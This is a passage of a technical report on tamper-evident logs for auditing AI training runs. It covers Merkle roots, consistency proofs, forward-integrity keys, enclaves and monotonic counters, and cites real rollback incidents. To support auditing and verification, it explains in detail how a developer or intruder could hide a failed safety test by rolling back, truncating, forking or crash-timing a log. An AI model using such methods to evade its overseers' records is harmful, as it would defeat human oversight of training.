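Collecting roots frequently protects better against a process that takes over partway through a run than against a developer that was dishonest from the start. An intruder that gains control after the auditor has received R6 can use the signing key to sign whatever it likes, but it can't remove e5 without failing the next consistency check. A dishonest developer can look at the test result before it logs e5 and hands over R6, and can decide not to log the test at all. No comparison of roots would reveal that omission. Either of them could also create a split view by continuing to extend the old log for one auditor while showing the new one to everybody else.

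### An accidental rollback

In February 2017, a public certificate log run by the security company Venafi went through almost exactly this sequence by accident. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported it the same day. (An STH, or signed tree head, is Certificate Transparency's term for a signed root.)

According to a timeline Venafi later published, the log's backups began to fail during an outage at Amazon's storage service, while the log kept growing. At 18:42 the log published a signed root over 90,167 entries. Amazon's systems then shut down the machine, and its replacement automatically restored the last successful backup, from 17:36. At 22:23 the restored log published a signed root over 90,161 entries. Venafi noticed within about two minutes and stopped the server, but nine monitors, which are programs that watch such logs, had already received the second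 root.

Ayer requested a consistency proof between the two sizes, and the log returned an invalid one. Ayer had also saved an earlier copy of the entry at position 90,160, where the log was now serving a different certificate. The proof failed because the two versions had different entries at the same positions. If the restored log had only been out of date, its root would have been consistent with the larger one.

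The people who oversee these logs then disagreed about what to do. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency specification, argued that the log might still meet the intent of the system if every certificate in the bad version was also in the good one. Ayer replied that a signed root can't be withdrawn. Any program that had received the bad root would keep reporting misbehavior unless somebody built a system for revoking roots. Three years later, in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020), Ayer likewise told the operator of another log that the fault could not be fixed in the existing log.

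In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. Four involved inconsistent signed roots, and all four were fatal to the log. Ayer attributes one to an operator who reused a signing key for a test log and another to an operator who connected a test log to the storage of a live one. A failed consistency check in a training log could likewise come from a mistake rather than a deliberate rollback, and the roots alone would not show which.

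A developer can avoid Venafi's mistake by keeping the log out of the backups used to restore the rest of the training system. If the developer must restore the log, it should obtain the last root it published and check that the restored log produces the same root before signing anything new.

### When the weights go back and the log goes forward

Developers often return to earlier checkpoints during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this in unusual detail. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, and its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. When the loss spiked, meaning the model's error suddenly jumped, their standard response was to resume from the latest checkpoint. They went back further than that 40 times during the model's main training, once by 4,217 steps. The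 team calls these cases rollbacks, but only the weights returned to an earlier state, while the record of the training run stayed intact.

In one difficult stretch, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at nearly the same place, and they got past it only by going back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards they resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000. An auditor who treated every return to old weights as suspicious would have flagged all of these restarts.

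The weights can go back without the log doing so. In the running example, suppose the developer responds honestly to the failed test, goes back to checkpoint B and trains on different data. It keeps all eight existing entries and adds three more:

| Entry | Content | Parent checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| e8 | Restart: B failed the safety test in e5; training resumes with a new data manifest | B (e4) |
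| e9 | Checkpoint D (step 3,000) | B (e4) |
| e10 | Evaluation of D, which passes | |

The checkpoints now form a branching history, while the log remains a single list:

```
A (e2) ──── B (e4) ──┬── C (e6)   abandoned
                     │
                     └── D (e9)   continued
```

An auditor who holds R8 can check the new root, R11, with a single hash that covers e8 to e10. The proof succeeds, and anyone can still read the failed test in the log.

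Marin, a project that develops language models in public, did something very similar with a 32-billion-parameter model. In the last stage of training, from step 160,000 to step 192,000, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on a set of school mathematics problems. The developers found that some of the test questions had slipped into the training data in a different format, which had apparently lowered the score. They also found a fault in how they shuffled the data. They went back to step 160,000, changed the data and the shuffling method, and trained again. The score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

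Marin failed a test, went back, changed something and tested again. Someone cheating would follow the same steps, but Marin published both attempts and its reason for the second. A restart entry doesn't show that the restart was justified, but it lets an auditor count the attempts and ask about them.

Abandoned branches also matter for measuring how much training took place. Marin reports a total of about 6.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for the final model, and explains that this excludes 1.07 trillion used in an abandoned attempt. Excluding them is reasonable when describing the finished model, but under a treaty that limited computing, it would leave out training equal to about a sixth of the reported total. Looking only at the surviving branch can also make a run seem much smoother than it was. In the first phase of the large *K2-Horizon* run, 184 of the 267 loss spikes occurred on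 branches that the developers later abandoned.

### What a restart entry should record

The entry needs to identify the parent checkpoint by its hash, because step numbers repeat after a rollback. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a training run for a 120-billion-parameter model in which an error corrupted the checkpoint from step 3,009. The developers resumed from step 2,909, so the logs contain two records for each step in between.

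The record of a rollback also needs to include what happened to the optimizer state. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes keeping extra checkpoints that contain only the weights, so that if training goes wrong, it can restart from them with a fresh optimizer state. An auditor who reran such a restart with the old optimizer state would get a different result and might wrongly suspect fraud.

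The entry should also record configuration changes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that training became unstable twice and that the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint each time. They traced the first instability, at around 8 trillion tokens, to a reduction in numerical precision, which they reversed. They never found the cause of the second. They restarted from the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate immediately and shortened the planned run. Developers can therefore honestly give "cause unknown" as the reason for a restart, and an auditor who refused to accept that would encourage them to invent a cause.

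An auditor can check some reasons for a rollback. An automatic monitor on the *K2-Horizon* run triggered a restart if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. If a developer logged such a rule in advance and then logged the loss at every step, an auditor could confirm that each automatic restart met the rule's conditions, assuming the logged losses were genuine.

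The developer should add the restart entry and send the auditor the new root before training resumes. Otherwise the developer could try several restarts in private and log only the one that went well.

### Deleting old checkpoints

*K2-Horizon* deleted most of its checkpoints over time, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, or about one in twenty. Even small projects run out of space. *HobbyLM* (2026) filled a machine's storage with 8.5-gigabyte checkpoints, and changed its backup program to delete a local copy only after confirming that the upload succeeded.

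Deleting a checkpoint file leaves the log's roots and consistency proofs intact, but deleting log entries is riskier. Crosby and Wallach describe a method for deleting entries, which they call safe deletion. Each entry carries a label, such as "keep", and each node of the tree carries the label if anything below it does. The hashes cover the labels as well as the entries. The writer can then delete any subtree without a "keep" label and leave only the hash and label of its top node. If an auditor later asks for a missing entry, the writer shows that it belonged to a subtree in which no entry was labeled "keep". In a test on four million events, the method removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes.

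Crosby and Wallach rely on the people who submit events to label them correctly. A developer that labels its own entries could leave a failed test unmarked and delete it later with a valid proof. A training log would be safer if the auditor decided in advance which kinds of entry the developer must keep, and checked the labels as they arrived.

Safe deletion can also make an honest log look as if someone had rolled it back. Suppose the writer deletes e4 and e5 and keeps only h45, and an auditor who still holds R5 asks for a proof that R8 extends it. The proof needs h4, which the writer no longer has, so the auditor can't tell the deletion from a rollback. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to finish any checks that involve the affected roots before the writer deletes the entries. Since a leaf hash takes only 32 bytes, a developer that needs space would do better to delete the checkpoint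 files and keep all the hashes.

Before the run starts, the developer should also specify which files it will keep, for instance in the configuration entry, e1. If it chooses afterwards, it can delete the checkpoints that would look worst under inspection. A rule that keeps only every 5,000th step isn't quite enough, because it would discard checkpoints that later turn out to be the parents of restarts, such as the one from step 196,000 in the *K2-Horizon* run. Without the parent, an auditor can't re-execute the start of either branch. Keeping only the weights would take an eighth of the space, by the estimate in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*. An auditor could then still repeat a safety test on the checkpoint, but couldn't reproduce the training that followed if that training had continued with the old optimizer state.

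## What remains when the writer can change the stored root

In the example, the auditor detected the rollback because it had kept its own copy of R8. A developer might instead store the roots on the same disks as the log, under the same administrator, and show them to an auditor on request. A writer that rolls back the log can then roll back the stored root too.

### Why a restored log passes every check

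The argument for this has three premises:

1. The auditor decides using only the state that the writer presents and some public keys that stay the same throughout the run.
2. The writer can save its complete state at a time t and restore it later.
3. If an honest run really stopped at time t, the auditor accepts its record.

Consider two possible histories of the example run. In one, the developer runs out of money after e4, so the log has five entries and the stored root is R5. In the other, the developer continues to e7, dislikes the failed safety test, and restores everything to how it stood after e4. Both histories leave the same files, byte for byte. If $S_t$ is the state at time t, $K$ is the set of public keys and $V$ is the auditor's check, then

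$$S_t^{\text{restored}} = S_t^{\text{honest}} \;\Rightarrow\; V(S_t^{\text{restored}}, K) = V(S_t^{\text{honest}}, K) = \text{accept}$$

A more elaborate check doesn't help. If the auditor asks questions, the writer can give the same answers in both histories because the state is the same. If the auditor inspects random entries, the chance of rejection is also the same, so an auditor who rejected 30% of restored logs would also reject 30% of honest ones.

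The auditor could drop the third premise and refuse any log that ends early. The writer would then restore the log, retake the test until it passed, and train to the end. The final log would look like the record of an honest run that passed the first time.

So the auditor needs at least one fact that the writer can't reset and that differs between the two histories. A copy of R8 in the auditor's own files meets both conditions. Public keys and today's date don't help, because they are the same in both histories. Hardware can also hold a suitable fact, for instance in a monotonic counter, a stored number that software can raise but never lower.

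With a Merkle log and consistency proofs, an auditor needs to keep only the log's size and latest root, about 40 bytes. Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes a tamper-evident structure similar to the history tree. The verifier for that structure keeps the log's size, its latest hash and a short list of earlier hashes, at most 20 for a million entries.

Chu and colleagues distinguish rollbacks that happen while a program is running from those that happen while it is stopped. A running logging program can keep the current hash in protected memory and detect if the disk returns to an older state. An attacker can avoid detection by crashing the program first, which clears the memory.

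### Signatures, timestamps, chains, backups and read-only files

Developers have several familiar ways of protecting a stored root. Each has some value, but none can show that the root is unchanged if the writer controls the protection.

A signature on a root proves that someone with the key approved that root at some time. An intruder who can write to the disk but can't reach the key therefore can't invent a log with a valid signature, but can still restore an old root, R5, with its original signature. If the developer was dishonest from the start, the signature helps only if a later signed root reaches somebody else, because the developer then can't disown it. A separate signing service could prevent some rollbacks by refusing to sign a log shorter than the last one, but it would have to store the last log's size where the writer can't change it.

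Timestamps from the writer's own clock are even weaker. If the restored log ends on Tuesday, its timestamps are all correct, and the auditor sees a run that ended on Tuesday. If the writer redoes the test on Friday, it can date the new entry to Tuesday. In Git, the version-control system, this takes almost no effort: Checkmarx's *Unverified Commits* explains that changing two settings on the local machine is enough to give a change a false date. The timestamps might expose an intruder that can't alter the clock, because an auditor could ask about the gap between Tuesday and Friday. (A timestamp from an outside service is a different matter, since the writer doesn't control that clock.)

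Chaining the roots, so that each one includes the previous one, adds little to a Merkle log. A writer who can change the stored root can still drop the latest links, because the first five links of a longer chain are themselves a valid chain. Chaining lets an auditor who has any later root check all the earlier ones, but consistency proofs already allow that.

Backups protect against loss, and after an attack they may be the only way to recover the deleted entries. But a writer that controls the backups can delete the entries there too, or roll the log back by restoring a backup taken after e4. A backup that the writer can't alter would expose the rollback if someone compared it with the log.

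Setting the log files to read-only stops a process without administrator rights, but the developer or a process with those rights can remove the setting. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. It mentions that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A printer works well against an intruder on the network, but a dishonest developer could print a new copy that ends at e4.

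### Keys that the machine erases

The second premise, that the writer can restore its complete state, fails if part of that state no longer exists. Logs with forward integrity, a property Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined in 1997, rely on this to protect entries made before a takeover.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine attaches a tag to each entry. The tag is a message authentication code, a short string that only someone with the secret key can compute or check. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next key and overwrites the old one. Leaving out the parts of the design that keep entries confidential, the rules are

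$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

where $A_j$ is the key for entry $e_j$, $Z_j$ is its tag, and $Y_j$ is a hash that covers every entry up to and including $e_j$. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, A0, from which it can compute all the others.

After logging e7, the machine has only A8. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to get A5 from it, so a process that takes over at this point can't make a valid tag for an altered e5. It can write anything from e8 onwards, which Schneier and Kelsey accept as unavoidable. If it takes over in the short time after the machine has tagged an entry but before the machine has replaced the key, it can forge that entry as well.

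Erased keys are most useful for protecting entries logged between one delivery of the root and the next. Suppose the auditor receives a root at midnight and a process takes over the logging machine at three in the afternoon. The midnight root protects everything logged before midnight, and the erased keys protect the entries from the next 15 hours. Schneier and Kelsey describe the time between deliveries as a trade-off for the system's designer. A machine that is likely to be compromised every minute should send out its entries about that often, while a safer one can wait longer. If a fast and reliable connection were always available, they would send each entry to the trusted machine at once.

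They also don't let the logging machine keep an unencrypted copy of A0. Otherwise an intruder could start a second log from the same key and present it in place of the first. The logging machine sends A0 to the trusted machine when the log begins, so the trusted machine has a record that the log exists and can detect the loss of the whole file.

An auditor has to check the tags on all the entries, even though the latest tag covers the whole log. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, show what can happen otherwise. In the example, a process that takes over after e7 could change the failed test in e5 to a pass, recompute the hashes that follow, and add an e8 with a genuine tag under A8. An auditor who checked only the tag on e8 would accept the log and miss that the old tags on e5, e6 and e7 no longer match.

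Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, because both tasks use the same secret key. That may be acceptable inside a company, but a state that let a rival audit its training would worry that the rival might invent a violation. Ma and Tsudik also give a version with public keys, in which an auditor can check the log but can't write to it.

Crosby and Wallach consider forward integrity as an alternative to their assumption that the log-keeper was never trustworthy. Under forward integrity, auditors would no longer need to confirm that each new entry was added correctly. They would still need consistency proofs, because a compromised machine could return the log to a point before the takeover and continue from there.

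### Cutting off the end of the log

A process that has just broken in benefits most from deleting the latest entries, which may record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and argue that neither Schneier and Kelsey's design nor Bellare and Yee's prevents it. If the process deletes e5, e6 and e7, the five remaining entries keep their original, valid tags. The trusted machine can't detect the deletion unless it has the expected entry count.

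One remedy would be to log an entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap would look suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that most logs record events, which don't arrive on a schedule. The objection seems weaker for a training run. An extra entry every minute would add only 1,440 a day, and a process that took over later couldn't recreate any entries it deleted, because their keys would be gone.

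Truncation also achieves less than a full rollback, because the next entry in the shortened log needs A5 and the process has only A8. The process can hide the failed test, but it can't log a pass in its place or write the tagged final entry that Schneier and Kelsey require to close a log. An auditor could check for this by sending a random number and asking the machine to log it. An honest run that had stopped after e4 would still have A5 and could comply. The auditor would have to treat a refusal as a failure, even though an honest machine that had lost its key in a crash couldn't comply either.

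Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to combine all the tags into one and erase the separate tags. A simple way to combine them is the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and can be undone by applying it again with the same string:

$$T_n = T_{n-1} \oplus \text{MAC}_{A_{n-1}}(e_{n-1})$$

Here $T_n$ is the combined tag for the first $n$ entries. After $e_7$, the machine stores only $T_8$. To cut the log back to five entries, the process needs $T_5$. It could get this by removing the tags of $e_5$, $e_6$ and $e_7$ from $T_8$, but computing those tags requires $A_5$, $A_6$ and $A_7$, which the machine doesn't store. The process could delete the whole log and start again, but it can't shorten the existing log and keep it valid.

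### Nitro

Nitro, a recent system, uses combined tags to protect a computer's log of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built it to improve on two earlier systems (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). KennyLoggings saves its tags in readable form next to the log, so an attacker can roll back the stored tag by deleting the latest entries and restoring an old tag that matches what remains. QuickLog2 avoids this problem by saving only one combined tag, but if that tag doesn't match, the auditor can't tell from it where the log changed.

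Nitro keeps the combined tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy to disk. The encryption uses a value derived from the current secret, which the machine then overwrites, so an attacker who takes over later can't decrypt an old copy and pass it off as the current tag. An auditor who has the first secret can recompute every saved copy and find the last one that matches, which shows how much of the log is still intact.

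Zhao and colleagues tested the systems with seven demanding workloads on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores, repeating each test 30 times. Nitro lost between 0% and 2.17% of the log data, depending on the workload, while QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under these conditions, and 2 to 10 times better on more ordinary workloads.

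The losses matter because a dropped entry leaves the same gap as an omitted one, and an intruder may be able to cause losses by overloading the machine. A log of checkpoints and tests grows far too slowly to have this problem. But a developer could also run a system such as Nitro on the machine that stores the training log, where it might record the commands an intruder used to overwrite that log.

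Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software like theirs can't stop an attacker from wiping the log. They assume that the machine regularly sends its records to a trusted machine, that nobody can recover a secret once it has been overwritten, and that the attacker couldn't read the secrets before taking over the machine.

A developer that was dishonest from the start doesn't fit those assumptions. It can copy the first key on the first day, compute every later key from it, and produce a new log with valid tags whenever it wants. Nitro's auditor chooses the first secrets and loads them onto the server, but a developer that controls the server can read them as they arrive. The auditor can't tell from the tags whether every copy of a key has been deleted. An honest developer could also undermine the scheme by accident if a routine backup saved the machine's memory with the keys in it.

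### Git's movable branch names

Git protects a project's history better than it protects the record of which version is newest. Each saved version, called a commit, contains the root of a tree of hashes over the project's files and the hashes of the commits before it. Changing an old commit would therefore change the hash of every later one. But a branch name, such as "main", is just a small file containing the hash of the branch's newest commit. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that Git replaces that hash every time the branch gets a new commit.

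Programmers can sign commits, but Git doesn't sign branch names. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes how a hostile server can exploit this by pointing a branch to an earlier commit or to a commit from another branch. A programmer who downloads the project gets a commit with a valid signature, and nothing in the project's files shows that a newer one existed.

Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues (2016), in *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions*, studied these attacks as a way to put security holes back into software. If a commit fixes a vulnerability, a server can restore the vulnerability by hiding the commit, without forging anything. Santiago Torres-Arias had told Git's developers the year before that an attacker who doesn't control the server can intercept the traffic between GitHub and a programmer instead (Torres (2015), in *[RFC] Malicously tampering git metadata?*).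 The attack works even if everyone signs every commit.

Signatures offer some protection, but few programmers use them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 60 open-source projects over five years and found that only 10% of commits had a verified signature. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that even when a commit is signed, someone without the key can turn it into a second commit with the same files and metadata and a valid signature, but a different hash. A training log would be safer if it left signatures out of the data it hashes, so that the same contents always have the same root.

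Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a signed log of every change to a branch name, and a later system, gittuf, develops the idea. Whenever programmers update a branch, they add a signed entry to a hash chain, recording which commit the branch now points to. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to replace part of a branch's history, and gittuf lets them record the replacement in a new entry, similar to a restart entry in a training log. Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on large projects, including Git itself and the cluster-management system Kubernetes. It added less than 4% to the storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each update.

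If the server moves a branch back to an earlier commit but leaves gittuf's log unchanged, the branch no longer matches the log's last entry. The server could roll back the log as well, but any programmer who had already downloaded a later entry could detect that. Someone downloading the project for the first time would have no earlier copy to compare it with. Yelgundhalli and colleagues exclude attacks in which the server keeps presenting old data from their analysis, because they expect programmers to communicate enough outside Git that somebody would notice. That assumption is reasonable for a busy software project, but the auditor of a training run may hear about the run only from its developer.

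Copies outside the writer's control have exposed rewritten histories. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* analyzed 111 million public projects in Software Heritage, an archive that keeps the old version of a project's history when its owner replaces it. The histories of about 1.22 million projects, or 1.1%, had been rewritten at least once, for a total of 8.7 million rewritten histories. Some owners had changed the software's license retroactively.

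## Keeping the root in hardware counters and enclaves

A writer who rolls back a log can also restore its earlier root, but can't lower a monotonic counter. Engineers tie the counter to the root with a signature, a procedure called sealing.

The writer must not have the signing key, so engineers usually keep the key in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The processor isolates the one program or virtual machine in an enclave from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. Remote attestation lets outsiders verify which program the enclave runs. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.

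### Sealing a root

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2026), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe the procedure that most such systems follow. For a training log, it has four steps:

1. The enclave computes the root $R$ over the log.
2. It joins the root to the counter's new value $c$, hashes the result and signs the hash. The signature is the seal: $\sigma = \text{Sign}_K(H(R \parallel c))$.
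3. It saves the root, the value and the seal on an ordinary disk, which the writer may control.
4. When someone later loads the log, the enclave checks the signature and compares $c$ with the counter's current value. If they differ, it rejects the log. If they match, it recomputes the root from the entries and compares that too.

If the counter starts at zero and rises by one for each entry in the example run, the seal on R5 contains the value 5, and the counter stands at 8 after e7. If the writer restores the disk to its state after e4, the enclave rejects the seal it finds there, which is genuine but contains 5 instead of 8. Changing the 5 to an 8 would invalidate the signature.

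The enclave's program also has to reject any root that doesn't extend the last one. Otherwise the writer could have it seal the shortened log with the value 9. A consistency proof is enough for this check.

The writer could record the enclave's response after e4 and replay it to a remote auditor after e7. To prevent this, the auditor sends a new random number with each request, and the enclave signs that number together with the current root.

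The writer might also run two copies of the enclave. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) calls this a forking attack. One copy could log the failed test while the other, which stopped at e4, answers the auditor. If both copies share a counter, the second can detect that it is out of date, but only if it reads the counter before each answer, not just at startup.

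### When a crash looks like an attack

Suppose the machine raises the counter from 5 to 6 for the failed test and loses power before it saves the new seal. The disk holds a seal with the value 5, and the counter stands at 6. A writer who had deleted e5 would leave the machine in the same state. Parno, Lorch and colleagues point out in their 2011 paper *Memoir* that the protected program then becomes permanently unusable, because no seal on the disk can ever match the counter.

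Saving the seal before raising the counter prevents this lockout, but it allows a different attack. The writer lets the enclave seal the failed test with the value 6, cuts the power before the counter rises, and starts again from R5. The writer then repeats the test until it passes, and the enclave seals the pass with the value 6 as well. Once the counter reaches 6, both versions have a valid seal, and the writer can keep either one.

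Burke and colleagues use a remedy from an earlier system, Ariadne, in which the enclave raises the counter by two after any crash. In the example, the counter goes from 5 to 7, so no seal with the value 6 can ever become current. The enclave seals the recovered log with the value 7.

Neither order protects an entry that the enclave hasn't sealed yet. If a writer sees a bad test result and immediately cuts the power, e5 is lost without any rollback. Chu and colleagues make the same point about their PIN example, where rollback protection doesn't help if the program checks the PIN before forcing the new count onto the disk, because an attacker can crash the machine in between. A training log could reduce this risk by sealing a notice of each test before the test starts.

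### Slow counters and missing counters

In 2011, the most common hardware counter was the one in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip already in over 200 million computers. Parno and colleagues report that the TPM specification required the chip to support only one increment every five seconds. The chip also has a small amount of memory that survives a restart, but they expected it to last for only about 100,000 writes. At one write per second, it would wear out in less than 28 hours.

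Intel's first enclaves, SGX, came with a counter service that was faster but had similar problems. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, depending on the computer. The memory storing the counters became unusable after 1.05 million writes, which would take about three days at one write every 250 milliseconds, or two years at one per minute. *ROTE* also found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters.

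Deleting the counter may not help the writer if the enclave's program treats a missing counter as a failure. But if the program creates a new counter whenever it can't find the old one, the writer can restore R5 and start again.

According to Burke and colleagues, most recent enclave designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, have no counter of their own and must use one from a TPM, a separate security device or a counter service on the network. A counter inside a computer also can't move to another one. Brandenburger and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage, because cloud programs often move between machines. A training log has the same problem if its machine breaks down partway through the run.

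### Four remedies

*Memoir* replaces the counter with a hash of every request the protected program has received:

$$S_n = H(S_{n-1} \parallel r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the latest request, such as "append e5", and $S_n$ goes into the TPM's protected memory. The surrounding software saves each request to disk before passing it to the program. After a crash, the software gives the program the old state and the saved request, and the program hashes the two together. If the result matches the protected value, the saved request must have been the last one, so the program can safely carry it out again. If the writer substitutes an e5 that records a pass, the hash doesn't match.

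This works only if repeating a request always gives the same result. Appending an entry does, and for programs that use random numbers, *Memoir* generates the numbers from a stored seed. The protection added 76 milliseconds per request. A version that rarely writes to the memory that wears out is 17 milliseconds faster, but it needs a backup power supply that signals power cuts.

*ROTE* keeps the counters in a group of enclaves on different machines. When an enclave updates its state, it sends the new counter value to the others, and after a restart it asks them for the latest value. To tolerate $f$ compromised machines and $u$ unreachable ones, the group needs

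$$n = f + 2u + 1$$

members, and each update has to reach $f + u + 1$ of them. With one compromised and one unreachable machine, that means a group of four and updates that reach three. Any two sets of three out of four share at least two machines, and at least one of those is honest. A restarted enclave that hears from three machines therefore always learns the latest value. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were far apart.

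*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a similar service for cloud providers. Small programs called endorsers run in enclaves and hold the latest hash of a ledger in memory, while the ledger is in ordinary cloud storage. A reader sends a random number, and a majority of the endorsers must sign it together with the latest hash. The provider can replace endorsers when machines need maintenance.

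*Nimble* deals with crashes by saving the application's state before updating the ledger. The saved state is signed and numbered one higher than the ledger. If the application restarts and finds its storage one step ahead, the crash came between the two writes, and the application completes the ledger update. Delays were about 3 milliseconds with storage in memory and 30 milliseconds with a Microsoft cloud database.

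These three systems protect a short value, and the application has to keep its own data safe. *ROLLBACCINE*, by Chu and colleagues, copies every disk write to enclaves on backup machines, so it can also recover data that an attacker deletes, and it works with unmodified applications. To save time, it waits for the backups only when the application has asked for a write to be permanent, and copies the rest in the background. When a machine restarts, a third party must give it a new identity, so that an attacker can't keep the supposedly crashed machine running alongside its replacement.

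| System | What the auditor has to trust | What the system copies | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memoir* | The security chip and isolating software of one machine | Nothing | 76 ms per request |
| *ROTE* | That the writer can't reset the whole group of enclaves | Counter values | 1–2 ms per update on a local network |
| *Nimble* | The endorsers' enclaves | The latest hash | About 3–30 ms per request |
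| *ROLLBACCINE* | The main and backup enclaves, and a third party during recovery | Every disk write | At most 19% in most tests |

The exception for *ROLLBACCINE* was a simulated mail server that constantly requested permanent writes. Its throughput fell by 71%, and each operation took 2.7 times as long.

### Whether the delay matters for checkpoints

A database that handles requests one at a time and spends 76 milliseconds protecting each one could complete only 13 per second. A training run that saves 155 checkpoints a day has more than nine minutes between them, and even the TPM's five seconds is less than 1% of that interval. The sealing can also run in the background while training continues.

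Memory wear is manageable too. If the log gets two entries per checkpoint, one for the weights and one for a test, a 54-day run needs about 17,000 writes. That is about a sixth of the writes expected to wear out the TPM memory that *Memoir* uses, and less than 2% of the number the SGX counters withstood.

The delays would matter if the log recorded every training step. To reduce them, the enclave could seal one root for many entries, but the writer could then roll back any entries added since the last seal. Chu and colleagues criticize *Nimble*'s file-system test for this problem. The test grouped writes in batches of 100, so some writes that the file system had already reported as permanent could still be rolled back. A reasonable compromise for a training log would be to seal routine entries once a minute and tests and restarts immediately.

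So a developer needn't choose among these systems by speed. For a run that lasts months, surviving a machine failure is more important, which favors *ROTE* and *Nimble* over a single chip. *ROLLBACCINE* would suit the log better than the checkpoints, because copying one 15-terabyte checkpoint to a backup would take more than three hours over the 10-gigabit network connections its test machines had.

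### Permitting some rollbacks

All four systems treat any return to an old state as an attack or a failure. This isn't a problem for the log, because a restart entry records a return to earlier weights without shortening the log. But a developer may also want a counter to protect the record of which checkpoint is current, so that an intruder can't make the training program load the wrong weights. An ordinary sealing system would then block the developer from going back to checkpoint B.

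Burke and colleagues built REBOUND to allow such rollbacks and record them. In the example, B's weights have version number 5 because the counter was at 5 when the enclave sealed them, and the counter is now at 8. To go back to B, the developer submits a request with a reason. The enclave logs the request and checks that the developer has permission and that B is still eligible. It then creates version 9, which has the same hash as version 5 and a pointer to version 5. Finally, it logs the completed operation and seals everything with the value 9, so the old weights become part of a new state and the counter never decreases.

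REBOUND also prevents an attack called a second-order rollback. Suppose the developer withdraws B after the failed safety test so that nobody will restart from it. Weeks later, training goes wrong, and an engineer asks for the list of checkpoints suitable for a restart. An intruder who controls the storage returns the list from before the withdrawal, with its original seal and B's genuine weights.

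If a system seals only the current state, the engineer has no reason to be suspicious, because old versions normally have old seals and these seals are valid. The engineer loads B, and the system accepts it as an authorized rollback.

REBOUND stops this by keeping the versions, the list of restart points and the audit log in three append-only Merkle trees. It hashes their three roots together into one root and seals that:

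$$R = H(H_V \parallel H_S \parallel H_L)$$

The enclave accepts a list only with a proof under the current $R$, and the old list has no such proof. Withdrawing B adds a record to the tree instead of deleting B's entry, so an auditor can also see that the developer withdrew B on purpose. The developer can then delete B's weights to save space.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on a system that builds and releases software. REBOUND added less than a second to two small builds and about 10 seconds to one that normally took 220 seconds. Rolling back took about 20 seconds in total, of which REBOUND accounted for less than one. Each protected object took about 0.4 seconds to update at first and up to a second after 100 releases, compared with 30 to 40 milliseconds for *Nimble*. They attribute most of the difference to a software library that limits the rate of sealing.

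These delays grow with the number of objects. If a developer registered each of the 1,024 parts of a large checkpoint separately, an update could take 7 to 17 minutes, and the next checkpoint might arrive before the update finished. Registering one Merkle root for the whole checkpoint would avoid this.

REBOUND doesn't prevent someone with permission from ordering a harmful rollback, although they can't hide it. The conference reviewers listed the lack of rules for granting permission as a concern. In a training run, the developer would normally authorize its own rollbacks, so an auditor would get a complete list of them but couldn't stop any.

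### Hashes recorded by the AI chips

Sealing protects the entries the writer submits. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* proposes collecting some evidence without the writer's cooperation, by having AI chips log hashes of the weights in their memory.

The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly stop the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model the chip holds to the developer's storage, and hash the copy. The moments must be random because the developer could otherwise swap in false weights just before each one. The firmware would either keep the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip would wait for the server's acknowledgment before resuming.

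These hashes could expose a rollback that the developer left out of its log. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then record about 11,000 hashes in a week. If the developer deleted the last week of training from its log, the log would have no entries to match that week's hashes. But the hashes wouldn't reveal a deleted safety test, because they record which weights were in memory, not how the model performed.

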